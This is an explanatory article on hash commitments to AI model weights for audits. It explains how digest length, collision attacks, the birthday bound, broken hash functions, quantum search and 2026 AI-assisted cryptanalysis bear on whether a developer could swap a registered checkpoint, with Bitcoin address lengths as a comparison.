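# Hash commitments to AI model weights: what digest length guarantees an auditor

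## What a hash commitment is and how digest length limits it

A hash commitment is a short string that the owner of a file publishes so that somebody else can check the file against it later. The string is a digest, the fixed-length output of a hash function, which is a public procedure that anyone can run on a file of any size. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a different one. Software publishers post digests beside their downloads for this reason, and security researchers use them to prove that they knew of a flaw before they could safely describe it.

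In AI auditing, the file is typically a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at one point in training. It may also be an evaluation log or a record of training data. The developer registers the digest and keeps the file private. An auditor who receives a file months later can tell whether it is the registered one. Much of the literature calls the developer the prover, since it makes a claim about its AI system, and the auditor the verifier, since it checks that claim.

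The protection a hash commitment gives depends on the digest's length, n bits, and on who chose the files. A stranger needs about 2^n hash computations to find a different file that matches the registered digest. A developer who prepares two files before registering either needs only about 2^(n/2) to make their digests match. At 128 bits, no stranger could finish the search, but a developer could pay for the shorter one out of a small budget.

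### One checkpoint, from hashing to audit

Suppose a developer saves a 100-gigabyte checkpoint halfway through a training run. It runs the file through SHA-256, a hash function standardized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and gets 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. It sends the auditor those characters, the name of the function and the date, and stores the checkpoint. A year later, the auditor asks for the file, runs SHA-256 on it and compares the two strings. If they differ, the file is not the registered one, though the only change may be a flipped bit or a different file format. If they match, the auditor concludes that the two files are identical.

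Two recent designs for verifying AI systems commit to the model's weights once. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the system hashes its weights with SHA-256 at startup, and a verifier compares the result with the digest it expects. *Sable* (2026), a method for proving that a particular language model computed a particular output, reuses the same commitment in every proof.

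Hashing a very large file on one processor is slow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a scheme for auditing fine-tuning, cuts each tensor (a block of numbers inside the model) into fixed-size chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel and then hashes the list of chunk digests into one final value. A Merkle tree instead hashes digests in pairs, layer by layer, until one remains, which lets a verifier check one file among many without fetching the rest. With either method, the auditor must know the chunk size and order. Every intermediate digest must also be kept at full length, because if two different chunks had the same digest, swapping one for the other would leave the final digest unchanged.

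The registered digest must be stored where the developer cannot edit it. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) notes that hashing reduces each stored object to 32 bytes, but those 32 bytes still have to be kept somewhere trustworthy. In *MIRROR*, a scheme for protecting messages between AI agents, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary digest involves no secret key, so anyone who alters a message can recompute the digest to match, and the digest on its own authenticates nothing. A developer that held the only copy of the register could likewise replace both the file and its digest, whatever the digest's length.

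Cryptographers require a commitment to be binding, meaning the committer cannot feasibly open it to two different files, and hiding, meaning it leaks nothing about the file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines both properties using the example of an insurance company that passes an audit with one private model and might then quietly deploy another.

The word "feasibly" is necessary in that definition because different files with the same digest certainly exist. A 256-bit digest has 2^256 possible values, and there are vastly more possible checkpoints. Binding depends entirely on how much computation it takes to find two files with the same digest.

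A hash hides a file only if the file is hard to guess. Nobody knows how to invert SHA-256, but anyone can guess a file, hash the guess and compare the result with the commitment. A freshly trained checkpoint is far too unpredictable to guess, but an evaluation log that ends in one of a handful of verdicts can be guessed. So can a checkpoint that another company has already released, which means an outsider could confirm that the developer had registered a copy of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), which proposes hashing all traffic in and out of a data centre, warns that a verifier could recover very short model outputs by guessing. The usual remedy is for the developer to hash the file together with a salt, a secret random value without which nobody can test a guess, and to reveal the salt at the audit.

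A salt does not strengthen binding. *Sable*'s design lets the prover choose a 256-bit salt, and its soundness, the guarantee that a false claim will fail, holds for every salt value. The salt is meant for a hiding mode, and the published proofs set it to zero.

Even a perfectly binding commitment fixes only the bytes of a file. In April 2026 Anthropic published digests of vulnerability reports it could not yet release, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concede in a footnote to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the files behind them "could be empty". A matching checkpoint digest shows that the developer held this file when it registered the digest. It does not show whether the file came from the declared training run or whether it is the model that customers use.

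### Outsiders, insiders and three kinds of search

An attacker may look for a preimage, a second preimage or a collision. To find a preimage, the attacker starts with only a digest and looks for any file that hashes to it. To find a second preimage, the attacker starts with a given file and looks for a different file with the same digest. To find a collision, the attacker looks for any two different files with the same digest and is free to choose both. For a sound n-bit hash function, finding a preimage or a second preimage takes about 2^n hash computations, because each attempt has a one in 2^n chance of matching the target digest. Finding a collision takes about 2^(n/2), because a match between any two attempts is enough.

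Jacobs and Daemen (2016), in *Computer Security*, a university lecture course, use signed contracts to illustrate the difference between a second preimage and a collision. A digital signature covers the digest of a contract, so it fits any text with that digest. To make the signature on an existing contract fit another text, an attacker has to find a second preimage. Eve, who is buying Bob's house for 300,000 euros, needs only a collision because she prepares two contracts in advance with the same digest, one naming 300,000 and one naming 200,000. A notary signs the contract for 300,000, and Eve later disputes the price and produces the other, which the signature also fits. Jacobs and Daemen add that collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance, but not the reverse.

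A developer under audit is in Eve's position. It produces the file, decides when to hash it, and could hold a second file in reserve, such as a checkpoint of a model it did not declare. A thief who wants to swap the stored checkpoint, or a cloud host that wants to hide damage to it, must match a digest that someone else has already registered, which takes a second preimage. A developer that registered an honest checkpoint and later wants to replace it also needs a second preimage. The developer has to search for a collision before registration, so a registration deadline can limit the search.

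Some systems need only second-preimage resistance. In the scheme of Lun and colleagues, an honest sender transmits the same message, or its digest, over several routes, and the receiver accepts only the digest that arrives over a majority of them. An attacker who controls a route would have to find another message that matches a digest the attacker did not choose, so Lun and colleagues state that they need second-preimage resistance and not collision resistance. This is right for their setting, but it depends on the sender being honest. An auditor cannot assume that, because the sender is the party being audited.

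Random values can close the gap if the suspect party does not control them. In the NIST guidance *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, Dang (2012) considers a message that one party drafts and another signs. If the signer mixes fresh random bits into the message before hashing it, two messages that the drafter prepared in advance are much less likely to collide. Dang adds that the technique gives verifiers no extra protection from a misbehaving signer, who picks the random bits and can search for a collision that includes them. Likewise, a salt that a developer picks for its own checkpoint gives an auditor no extra protection from that developer.

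Experienced people confuse these properties. Carlini and colleagues say that their commitments rely on preimage resistance, the difficulty of learning a document from its digest, and that for similar reasons Anthropic could not later reveal a different document with the same digest. Preimage resistance helps keep the reports secret, but it does not establish binding, because Anthropic wrote the documents and a dishonest committer would look for a collision. The mistake is harmless here because the digests have 224 bits, so finding a collision would take about 2^112 computations. If the digests had 96 bits, cheating would appear to take 2^96 computations by the same reasoning, but it would actually take about 2^48, which a desktop computer could do in a few days.

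### The birthday bound

The saving comes from the number of possible pairs. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly above one half, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any of them could match. This surprises most people because they think only of the 22 pairs that include themselves.

The birthday calculation also applies to digests if we treat each digest as a random draw from 2^n equally likely values. Hashing q different files gives q(q − 1)/2 pairs of digests, or roughly q²/2. Each pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so the expected number of matching pairs is about q²/2^(n+1). That number reaches one when q is about 1.4 × 2^(n/2), which is why the exponent is halved.

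For the probability, take the hashes in order. The second digest avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/2^n. The third avoids both of its predecessors with probability 1 − 2/2^n, and so on until the last, which avoids the q − 1 before it with probability 1 − (q − 1)/2^n. The chance of no collision at all is the product of these terms. For small x, 1 − x is very nearly exp(−x), so the product is close to exp(−q(q − 1)/2^(n+1)). Dropping the small difference between q(q − 1) and q² gives

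P(at least one collision after q hashes) ≈ 1 − exp(−q²/2^(n+1)).

The same expression gives the average number of hashes needed to find a collision, which equals the sum, over every q, of the probability that q hashes have produced no collision yet. Approximating that sum by the integral of exp(−q²/2^(n+1)) gives √(π/2) × 2^(n/2), or about 1.25 × 2^(n/2) hashes. The rule that a collision takes about 2^(n/2) hash computations, rather than 2^n, is called the birthday bound.

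A search for a collision in an n-bit digest has a 39% chance of success after 2^(n/2) hashes and an 86% chance after twice as many. For smaller searches, the probability falls roughly with the square of the number of hashes, so a developer that can compute only a hundredth of 2^(n/2) hashes has about one chance in 20,000 of finding a collision.

In *Colliding Secure Hashes*, Buchanan (2023) compared the two kinds of search on a digest of only 32 bits. Matching the digest of a given message took almost 3 billion attempts and nearly 24 minutes, while finding any two messages with the same digest took about 66,000 attempts and less than a tenth of a second. The formulas predict averages of 4.3 billion and 82,000 attempts, so both searches took somewhat fewer attempts than average, and the gap between them was close to the predicted one.

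### What each length costs to defeat

Cankaya and colleagues put the speed of one specialised chip at 200 trillion hashes a second. The figure comes from Bitcoin mining, in which miners compete to compute SHA-256 hashes as fast as possible. Dividing the expected number of hashes by that rate gives the following times for a single chip.

| Digest length | Hashes for a collision, 1.25 × 2^(n/2) | Time for a collision | Time for a second preimage, 2^n hashes |
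|---|---|---|---|
| 96 bits | 3.5 × 10^14 | about 2 seconds | 13 million years |
| 128 bits | 2.3 × 10^19 | 32 hours | 5 × 10^16 years |
| 160 bits | 1.5 × 10^24 | 240 years | 2 × 10^26 years |
| 256 bits | 4.3 × 10^38 | 7 × 10^16 years | 2 × 10^55 years |

With a 128-bit digest, an insider with one chip needs a day and a half to break the commitment, while an outsider with the same chip needs several million times the age of the universe. Calling a digest length "secure" therefore means little without specifying the attacker.

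These times are a benchmark rather than a forecast, because a mining chip hashes only Bitcoin block headers, which have a fixed format, and can't process model files. Cankaya and colleagues, who used the rate to estimate how many messages a verifier could guess in a month, expect that an attacker hashing longer inputs would need a custom chip and would run 10 to 100 times slower. At that speed, finding the 128-bit collision would take between two weeks and four and a half months.

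Using more chips in parallel shortens the attack. A thousand chips at the full mining rate would need about two minutes at 128 bits and about three months at 160 bits. With the slowdown for longer inputs, they would need between 2.4 and 24 years at 160 bits. Whether 160 bits is enough therefore depends on the attacker's budget, so an auditor who accepts that length is making a judgement about that budget.

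No such judgement arises at 256 bits. Buchanan gives the hash rate of the entire Bitcoin network in December 2023 as about 540 quintillion a second, equal to some 2.7 million of these chips. A network of that size would get through the 128-bit search in a fraction of a second and would still need around 25 billion years at 256 bits. (Buchanan's article prints a far larger number of years, which appears to be a count of seconds.)

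The probability formula is useful when an attacker has limited time. One chip running for a month computes about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes. With that many hashes, a collision is almost certain for a 128-bit digest. The chance falls to about one in 11 million for a 160-bit digest and about one in 10^36 for a 256-bit digest.

Buchanan has published a collision in SHA-256 truncated to 96 bits, found in about 64 hours on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. The card's benchmark speed is 5.4 billion hashes a second, about 37,000 times slower than the mining chip, so the table's two seconds would become about 18 hours. Buchanan attributes the longer time to code that was less well optimised than the benchmark's. If the search needed the average number of hashes, the card ran at a little over a quarter of its benchmark speed, which is plausible for a hobby project. One run cannot confirm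 the factor of 1.25, but it confirms the table's rough scale and shows that a 96-bit commitment gives no protection against a committer who owns a gaming computer.

In that experiment, Buchanan kept only the first 48 and last 48 bits of the digest, so the two full digests look alike at both ends. People who compare digests by eye tend to check just those characters, so an auditor could miss the difference. A program can easily compare every character, which avoids the problem.

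Buchanan estimates, but does not demonstrate, that finding a collision for a 128-bit digest would cost about $93,000 at late-2023 rental rates. The search would take 26.6 years on one high-end graphics card, or about a month on a few hundred. The estimate assumes well-optimised code, and hardware has become faster since. The sum is trivial compared with the cost of training a large model, so anyone auditing a well-funded developer should assume that the developer can break a 128-bit digest it registered. Buchanan considers 224 bits probably fine and recommends 256 to anyone in doubt.

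### NIST's strength figures

NIST expresses the work these attacks require in bits of strength, where s bits means about 2^s operations. A sound function's collision strength is half its digest length. NIST's current reference page, *Hash Functions*, lists collision strengths of 128 bits for SHA-256, 192 for SHA-384 and 256 for SHA-512. SHA-224 and SHA3-224 have 112. The page lists SHA-1, which has a 160-bit digest, at below 80 bits because known flaws make it weaker than its length would suggest.

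The same page lists a preimage strength of 256 bits for SHA-256, which an auditor could easily quote by mistake. Dang says that when an application needs several properties of a hash function, the weakest of them sets its strength. A commitment by a party that might cheat needs collision resistance, so a SHA-256 commitment has a strength of 128 bits.

A truncated digest keeps only some of the hash function's output bits, usually because a full digest is awkward to print or store, and this makes it less secure. In Dang's example, cutting SHA-256 to its leftmost 96 bits lowers its collision strength from 128 bits to 48. A collision strength of s bits requires a digest of at least 2s bits. Dang also warns of attacks that exploit confusion over how many bits remain or which function produced them, so a register of checkpoints should record both next to each entry. In December 2022, NIST decided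 to withdraw Dang's document. It moved the supplementary material to its hash functions page, which still gives collision strength as half the output length.

The digest sets the strength, and a larger file does not raise it. With SHA-256, a larger file slightly lowers the second-preimage strength, to 232 bits for a one-gigabyte file in Dang's worked example.

Anthropic's later commitments use a generous digest length, though other parts of the process can still be weaker. On November 2, 2026, the public ledger of Anthropic (2026) held 7,349 commitments to findings about software vulnerabilities. Each is a 512-bit SHA-3 digest with a collision strength of 256 bits, compared with 112 bits for the April digests. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once Anthropic has revealed a finding, anyone can download the document behind it, compute the digest and compare it with the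 ledger. The document follows a strict format, with sorted keys and no spaces between tokens, so that differences in layout do not cause a mismatch.

Inside that document, though, the program that demonstrates the flaw appears only as a SHA-256 digest, so the commitment binds Anthropic to the text with 256 bits of strength and to the program with 128. Both are ample, but an auditor should check for the shortest digest in any nested commitment. The dashboard's front page prints only the first twelve hexadecimal characters of each entry, or 48 bits, and the full ledger is meant for the actual comparison. A reader who compared only those twelve characters would be relying on a truncated digest, for which a graphics card can find a collision in a fraction of a second by computing about 20 million hashes.

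Digest length has no bearing on dates either. Anthropic takes each entry's "date committed" from its own records and notes that this date can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the digest. To know when Anthropic became bound, a reader would need an independent record of when the digest appeared.

All the strengths for sound hash functions assume that the attacker can do no better than blind search. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues still described SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, as unbroken. Electric Coin Co.'s *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* reports that almost all older functions have been broken by collision attacks, the kind that matters most for a developer's commitment, and almost none by preimage attacks.

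## MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256: when a digest is weaker than its length suggests

A birthday search works against any hash function, so the birthday bound is an upper limit on collision resistance. A flaw in the function can let an attacker find collisions with far less computation. Cryptographers found such flaws in MD5 and SHA-1, the two most widely used hash functions before SHA-256, and reduced the computation needed to find a collision to less than 1/100,000 of what the digest length implied.

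### The MD5 and SHA-1 collisions

MD5 has a 128-bit digest, so a collision should take about 2^64 computations. In August 2004 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced MD5 collisions that had taken about an hour each on a large IBM computer. Within a few years, other researchers could find one in seconds on a laptop. But the first colliding files were short strings of meaningless data, and many companies kept using MD5 because they saw no way for a criminal to profit from such files.

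A chosen-prefix collision is more useful to an attacker, who picks two different meaningful files and adds computed bytes to each so that their digests match. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published the first one for MD5 in 2007. In December 2008 they and four others used the technique to forge a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to vouch for the identity of websites. A commercial authority signed what looked like an ordinary website certificate for the team. The signature was also valid for a second certificate with the same MD5 digest, which made the team an authority able to impersonate any secure website. Each attempt took a day or two on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. The team gave the forged certificate an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it.

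In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program whose makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate, so that Windows computers accepted the program as a genuine update. Stevens examined the certificate and concluded that they had used a chosen-prefix attack unlike any published one, so they evidently had capable cryptanalysts of their own. Published attacks therefore give only an upper limit on the computation needed to find a collision, and an auditor cannot rule out that a state or a very rich company knows a method that needs less.

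SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 computations. *Goodbye SHA-1* (Vumetric, 2022) recounts that researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google disclosed the first practical collision technique in February 2017. Their collision took about 2^63 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics card, and produced two PDF documents with visibly different contents and the same digest. A sound hash function with a 126-bit digest would have about the same collision resistance, so the flaw reduced SHA-1's effective digest length by about 34 bits.

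Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin followed in 2020 with a chosen-prefix collision, described in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They ran 900 gaming graphics cards for two months at a cost of about $75,000, and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000. They made two encryption keys in different people's names, and a signature certifying one key was also valid for the other.

Chosen-prefix collisions matter most to an auditor because a developer that plans to cheat needs the checkpoint it is willing to show to collide with the one it wants to keep in reserve, and a collision between two strings of noise is no use to it. With a sound function the distinction hardly matters, since blind search works about as well on variants of two chosen files as on random ones. Chosen-prefix collisions are harder to find than ordinary ones when the function is flawed, but for both MD5 and SHA-1 the first came only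 three years after the first ordinary collision, which is a short time to replace a function across a whole audit system. An auditor should therefore stop accepting new commitments under a function as soon as anyone publishes a collision of any kind. Even an ordinary collision can involve meaningful files, as the colliding SHA-1 PDFs of 2017 showed.

Old commitments are less vulnerable to new collision attacks. An attack discovered in 2030 would not help a developer replace a file it honestly registered in 2026, because that takes a second preimage, and nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack even on MD5. This holds only if the auditor can prove the date of registration, since a developer that could backdate an entry could use the new attack. Similarly, NIST has told US federal agencies since August 2015 to stop using SHA-1 to create signatures and time stamps, but still allows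 them to verify old signatures with it (NIST, 2022).

The official retirement of SHA-1 has taken decades. According to NIST (2022), the agency specified SHA-1 in 1995 and encouraged a rapid move to SHA-2 in 2006, the year after researchers announced a serious attack. It deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on January 1, 2017, according to SecurityWeek, weeks before the first collision. NIST will end the remaining protective uses by December 31, 2030, and plans to publish a revised standard without SHA-1 before then. Until that revision appears, an agreement that asks only for "a hash function in the federal standard" would still allow SHA-1, which anybody with $45,000 could have broken in 2020.

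### How much of SHA-256 researchers can break

SHA-256 mixes each block of a file in 64 steps. Cryptanalysts measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer steps. By 2008 they had reached 24. The best practical attack covered 28 steps from 2013 until 2024, when *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* extended it to 31, nearly half of the full 64.

Progress since then has been much faster. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the first practical attack on 35 steps. Shortly afterwards, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work for 36 steps to 2^58.1 computations. The graphics card in Buchanan's 96-bit experiment would take a little under two years to compute that many hashes, and a hundred such cards would take a week.

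The current record is 39 steps. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) estimates that finding a 39-step collision would take about 2^98.7 computations. The attack was developed on HashSmash, a public board where participants submit attacks on weakened hash functions and an automated judge tests the components. Nobody has run the attack in full or found a 39-step collision, and the estimate depends on a measured probability for the last part of the computation. The following table shows the fewest computations needed at each number of steps, taken from the earlier results collected in the same paper.

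| Steps, out of 64 | Lowest published cost of a collision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | practical | collision found in 2024 |
| 35 | practical | collision found in 2026 |
| 36 | practical, about 2^58 | collision found in 2026 |
| 37 | 2^79.1 | estimate |
| 38 | 2^90.9, with 17 GiB of memory | estimate |
| 39 | 2^98.7, with 1 MiB of memory | estimate |
| 64 | 2^128 | birthday search; no faster attack published |

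The figures come from slightly different ways of counting, so a difference of a few powers of two between rows means little. At the combined speed of all Bitcoin miners in late 2023, computing 2^98.7 hashes would take about 30 years.

SHA-256 has 64 steps, 25 more than the best attack reaches. With the methods of Li and colleagues, the estimated work rises from 2^58.1 at 36 steps to 2^79.1 at 37, 2^104.3 at 38 and 2^168 at 39. The last figure is above the birthday bound of 2^128, so blind search would take less work. Yet within six months Porechna and colleagues had reduced it to 2^98.7 with a different approach, so extrapolating from the work needed for one more step is unreliable. To help a cheating developer, an attack on all 64 steps would have to bring the work down from 2^128 to somewhere near 2^80. No published attack comes close, and SHA-256 remains a reasonable choice for a commitment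 registered today. But attacks have advanced by eight steps in two years, so an auditor has more reason than in 2023 to plan for replacing it.

### Quantum collision search

A large quantum computer could in theory find collisions in fewer operations than a birthday search, even if the hash function had no flaw. Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp published the standard algorithm in 1997. For an n-bit digest, it first computes about 2^(n/3) digests and stores them in a table. Each further file has a chance of 2^(n/3)/2^n, or 2^(−2n/3), of matching some entry, so an ordinary computer would need to try about 2^(2n/3) files on average. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of that number, which is 2^(n/3). For a 256-bit digest, each of the two stages takes about 2^85 operations, compared with 2^128 for a birthday search.

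The algorithm's weak point is its table, which for a 256-bit function would have about 5 × 10^25 entries of at least 32 bytes. The quantum computer would have to look up many entries at once in superposition, which ordinary memory does not allow. Daniel Bernstein argued in 2009 that anyone who could build that much hardware would do better to build ordinary processors. A birthday search divides almost perfectly among machines, so 2^(n/3) processors sharing 2^(n/2) computations would each do about 2^(n/6). At 256 bits that is about 2^43 steps, while the quantum algorithm, on hardware of similar size, would need about 2^85 steps in sequence.

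Bernstein's argument applies to algorithms that need an enormous memory. In 2017 Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher described one that needs only a small quantum memory and about 2^(n/5) entries of ordinary memory, but takes 2^(2n/5) operations. That is fewer than a birthday search needs on a single processor, but still about 2^102 for a 256-bit digest. A quantum computer as fast as the Bitcoin chip from the previous section would take a billion years, and no known design approaches that speed. Quantum computers are a much more urgent problem for the digital signatures around a commitment than for a 256-bit digest.

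### AI cryptanalysis in 2026

The attacks so far took human specialists years to develop. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had improved on published attacks within days. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two main results, each costing about $100,000 in model usage.

The first concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme proposed to NIST by its designers for protection against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In about 60 hours, the model found an attack that halves the effective key length. Recovering the secret key of the smallest version, HAWK-256, now takes about 2^38 operations instead of the 2^64 experts had expected. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

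The second result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The model sped up the best attacks on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. These attacks remain impractical because the attacker must first obtain the encryptions of 2^105 messages of its choosing, and they do not extend to the full cipher.

Neither scheme is a hash function. The only gains Anthropic listed against hash functions were improvements of less than tenfold in attacks on SHA-1 and the newer Poseidon. It listed none against SHA-256. A tenfold gain removes about 3.3 bits of strength. SHA-1 was already unfit for commitments, and losing 3.3 bits from SHA-256's 128-bit collision strength would make no practical difference. Halving the exponent, as happened with HAWK, would reduce the work of finding a SHA-256 collision to 2^64 operations, which a developer could perform. But AES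 is the better comparison, because both it and SHA-256 have been under public attack for more than two decades. The model gained between 8 and 10 bits against a weakened version of AES.

The two results also differ in how easily others can check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key, whereas experts must examine the argument for a claimed speed-up of an attack too large to run. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the AES result, which the model had found in a week. A hash collision is easy to verify because anyone can hash the two files. Estimates like the one for 39 steps of SHA-256 are hard to verify, and auditors should expect to see more of them than specialists can quickly review.

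Two more announcements followed at the end of the year, and news reports often conflated them. On November 30, Anthropic's results on lattices became public. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The affected standards include ML-DSA, which is used for signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, calculated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest standard versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now.

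On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about a different discovery: while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that the government had not named the affected standards either, or said whether the findings break them or only weaken them.

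The available evidence suggests that the weakness is not in hash functions. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had issued an advisory telling organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). These include digital signatures but not hash functions. On December 7 the *New York Times* reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of public-key methods, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026).

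The companies' assurance about post-quantum standards is weaker evidence on this point than it first appears. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, so a general break of SHA-2 and SHA-3 would have affected it. But its designers deliberately avoided relying on collision resistance, so a flaw that produced only collisions could break a developer's commitments without affecting SLH-DSA. CIRG has urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Auditors would learn far more from such a report on SHA-256 than from the December statement.

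### When the signature fails and the hash does not

A registered digest usually carries a digital signature, often an elliptic-curve one, which proves who registered it and often when. Someone who learned to forge these signatures could add false entries to a register, alter a date or put a different digest under the developer's name. Forging signatures would not help them make a second checkpoint match the original digest, because that depends only on the hash function.

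An auditor who received the digest directly and kept a copy could detect such a forgery by comparing it with that copy. Proving the forgery to a court or another government would be harder, since the developer could claim that the auditor's copy was false. Copies held by several independent parties from the start would help. The keeper of a register should also have the whole register re-signed under a post-quantum scheme before the old signatures become forgeable, because a new signature shows only that the entries existed at the time of signing. For the new scheme, CIRG recommends the highest security level that an application can support, hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations, and systems in which operators can quickly replace any one scheme.

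A flaw in the hash function also weakens the signature, because the signer signs the digest. Weaknesses in MD5 alone made it possible to forge the certificates of 2008 and 2012. Nobody had broken RSA, the algorithm used to sign them. An auditor who moves a register to a post-quantum signature but still accepts SHA-1 digests would have the same problem.

### Naming the function and registering two digests

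An audit agreement should name the exact hash function, because SHA-256 and SHA3-256 digests both have 64 hexadecimal characters and can't be told apart by looking. It should also specify what happens if researchers find a weakness in the function. The developer can hash its stored files again with a new function, but its new digest does not by itself show that it hashed the same files. The auditor should keep the old digest and, at the audit, require the files to match both.

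A developer can prepare for such a failure by registering two digests of every file from the start, each from a different hash function. To cheat, the developer would then need two files that collide under both functions, which is at least as hard as finding a collision in the stronger one. If SHA-256 failed completely, a SHA3-256 digest registered beside it would keep the commitment binding.

A second digest from a different hash function protects against a flaw in the first, but otherwise adds little collision resistance. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that if at least one of two n-bit functions processes a file block by block as SHA-256 does, finding a collision in both at once takes only about n/2 × 2^(n/2) hash computations. For two 256-bit functions this is 2^135, barely more than the 2^128 for one and far below the 2^256 expected of a single 512-bit digest. The second digest also has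 to be registered in full, because Krzysztof Pietrzak proved in 2007 that no general method can combine two hash functions into an output much shorter than both digests together and still guarantee the strength of the better one.

The two functions should come from unrelated designs. SHA-256 and SHA-512 would make a poor pair, because Li and colleagues used the same methods to attack 38 steps of both. SHA-3 has a different internal structure and came from a public competition that NIST began after the attack on SHA-1. Hashing a 100-gigabyte checkpoint a second time takes minutes, and the extra digest adds 32 bytes.

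Using two hash functions protects against a weakness in one of them only if both digests cover the complete file and the auditor requires both to match. Anthropic's vulnerability ledger instead takes a SHA-3 digest of a SHA-256 digest, so two demonstration programs with the same SHA-256 digest would both match the entry, however strong SHA-3 is. If the auditor accepted a match on either digest, the developer could choose the weaker function.

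Two digests also give an outsider two ways to test a guess at the file's contents, and a flaw in either hash function might reveal something about the file. If the contents need to stay secret, the developer should salt both digests.

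## Bitcoin and Ethereum: 160-bit digests and a different kind of attacker

A Bitcoin address works much like the registered digest of a checkpoint, in that somebody publishes a short digest now and reveals the hashed data later. Bitcoin and Ethereum users keep large sums at addresses of only 160 bits, so developers of both systems have had to work out who could find a collision, what the search would cost and whether it would be profitable.

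A blockchain is a public ledger that thousands of computers, called nodes, copy and check. Bitcoin uses 256-bit digests to identify transactions and blocks, and in the Merkle tree that ties transactions to their block. Its addresses, which specify where to send money, are 160-bit digests. A wallet makes an address by hashing the owner's public key with SHA-256 and then hashing the result with RIPEMD-160, an older function that produces the 160-bit digest. Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs called contracts, records a 256-bit digest of each contract's code but gives every account and contract a 160-bit address.

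For an address with a single owner, 160 bits is plenty. To spend the money, the owner reveals the public key behind the address and signs with the matching private key. A thief would need a different key pair whose public key hashes to the same address, which takes about 2^160 attempts to find. Finding a match for any one of a billion addresses would still take about 2^130. The owner chose the key and so could search for a collision instead, but a second key to the same address would only let the owner spend money they can already spend.

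### Shared addresses and BIP 141

Since 2012, a Bitcoin address can also hold the digest of a script, a short program that states the conditions for spending. Business partners might use a script that requires both their signatures. A dishonest partner could secretly prepare two scripts with the same digest, get the other partner to approve the harmless one, and later use the second script to take all the money. This requires only a collision, which takes about 2^80 computations to find. The dishonest partner is in the same position as Eve with her two house contracts, or a developer with two checkpoints.

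Lombrozo, Lau and Wuille (2015) proposed a change to Bitcoin's transaction format, *BIP 141*, that kept the 160-bit digest in addresses for a single public key but used a 256-bit SHA-256 digest in addresses for a script. They explained that 2^80 work was no longer infeasible, since miners had computed about 2^84 hashes by the end of 2015.

Gavin Andresen, formerly Bitcoin's lead developer, thought the longer digest was wasteful. In *Time to worry about 80-bit collision attacks or not?* (2016), he pointed out that a 160-bit digest would save 12 bytes per script address, almost 40% of the longer digest's length. He argued that wallets could easily block the attack, for example by making all partners commit to their keys at the start, and that a search would need to store about 2^80 values, far more than all the storage in the world could hold.

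Within hours, the cryptographer Ethan Heilman rebutted the storage argument, replying to Andresen that a search could use less than a kilobyte of memory and about 2^81.5 hashes in total. Andresen answered that such a search finds two arbitrary colliding values, which are useless to a thief who needs two working scripts. But the thief can make half the attempts versions of the harmless script and half versions of the dishonest one. About half of all pairs then combine one of each, so the search needs only about 1.4 times as many hashes. Heilman (2026), in *"wrapped Taproot" from RIPEMD-160 collisions*, put the work needed for a useful collision at about 2^81 with realistic memory.

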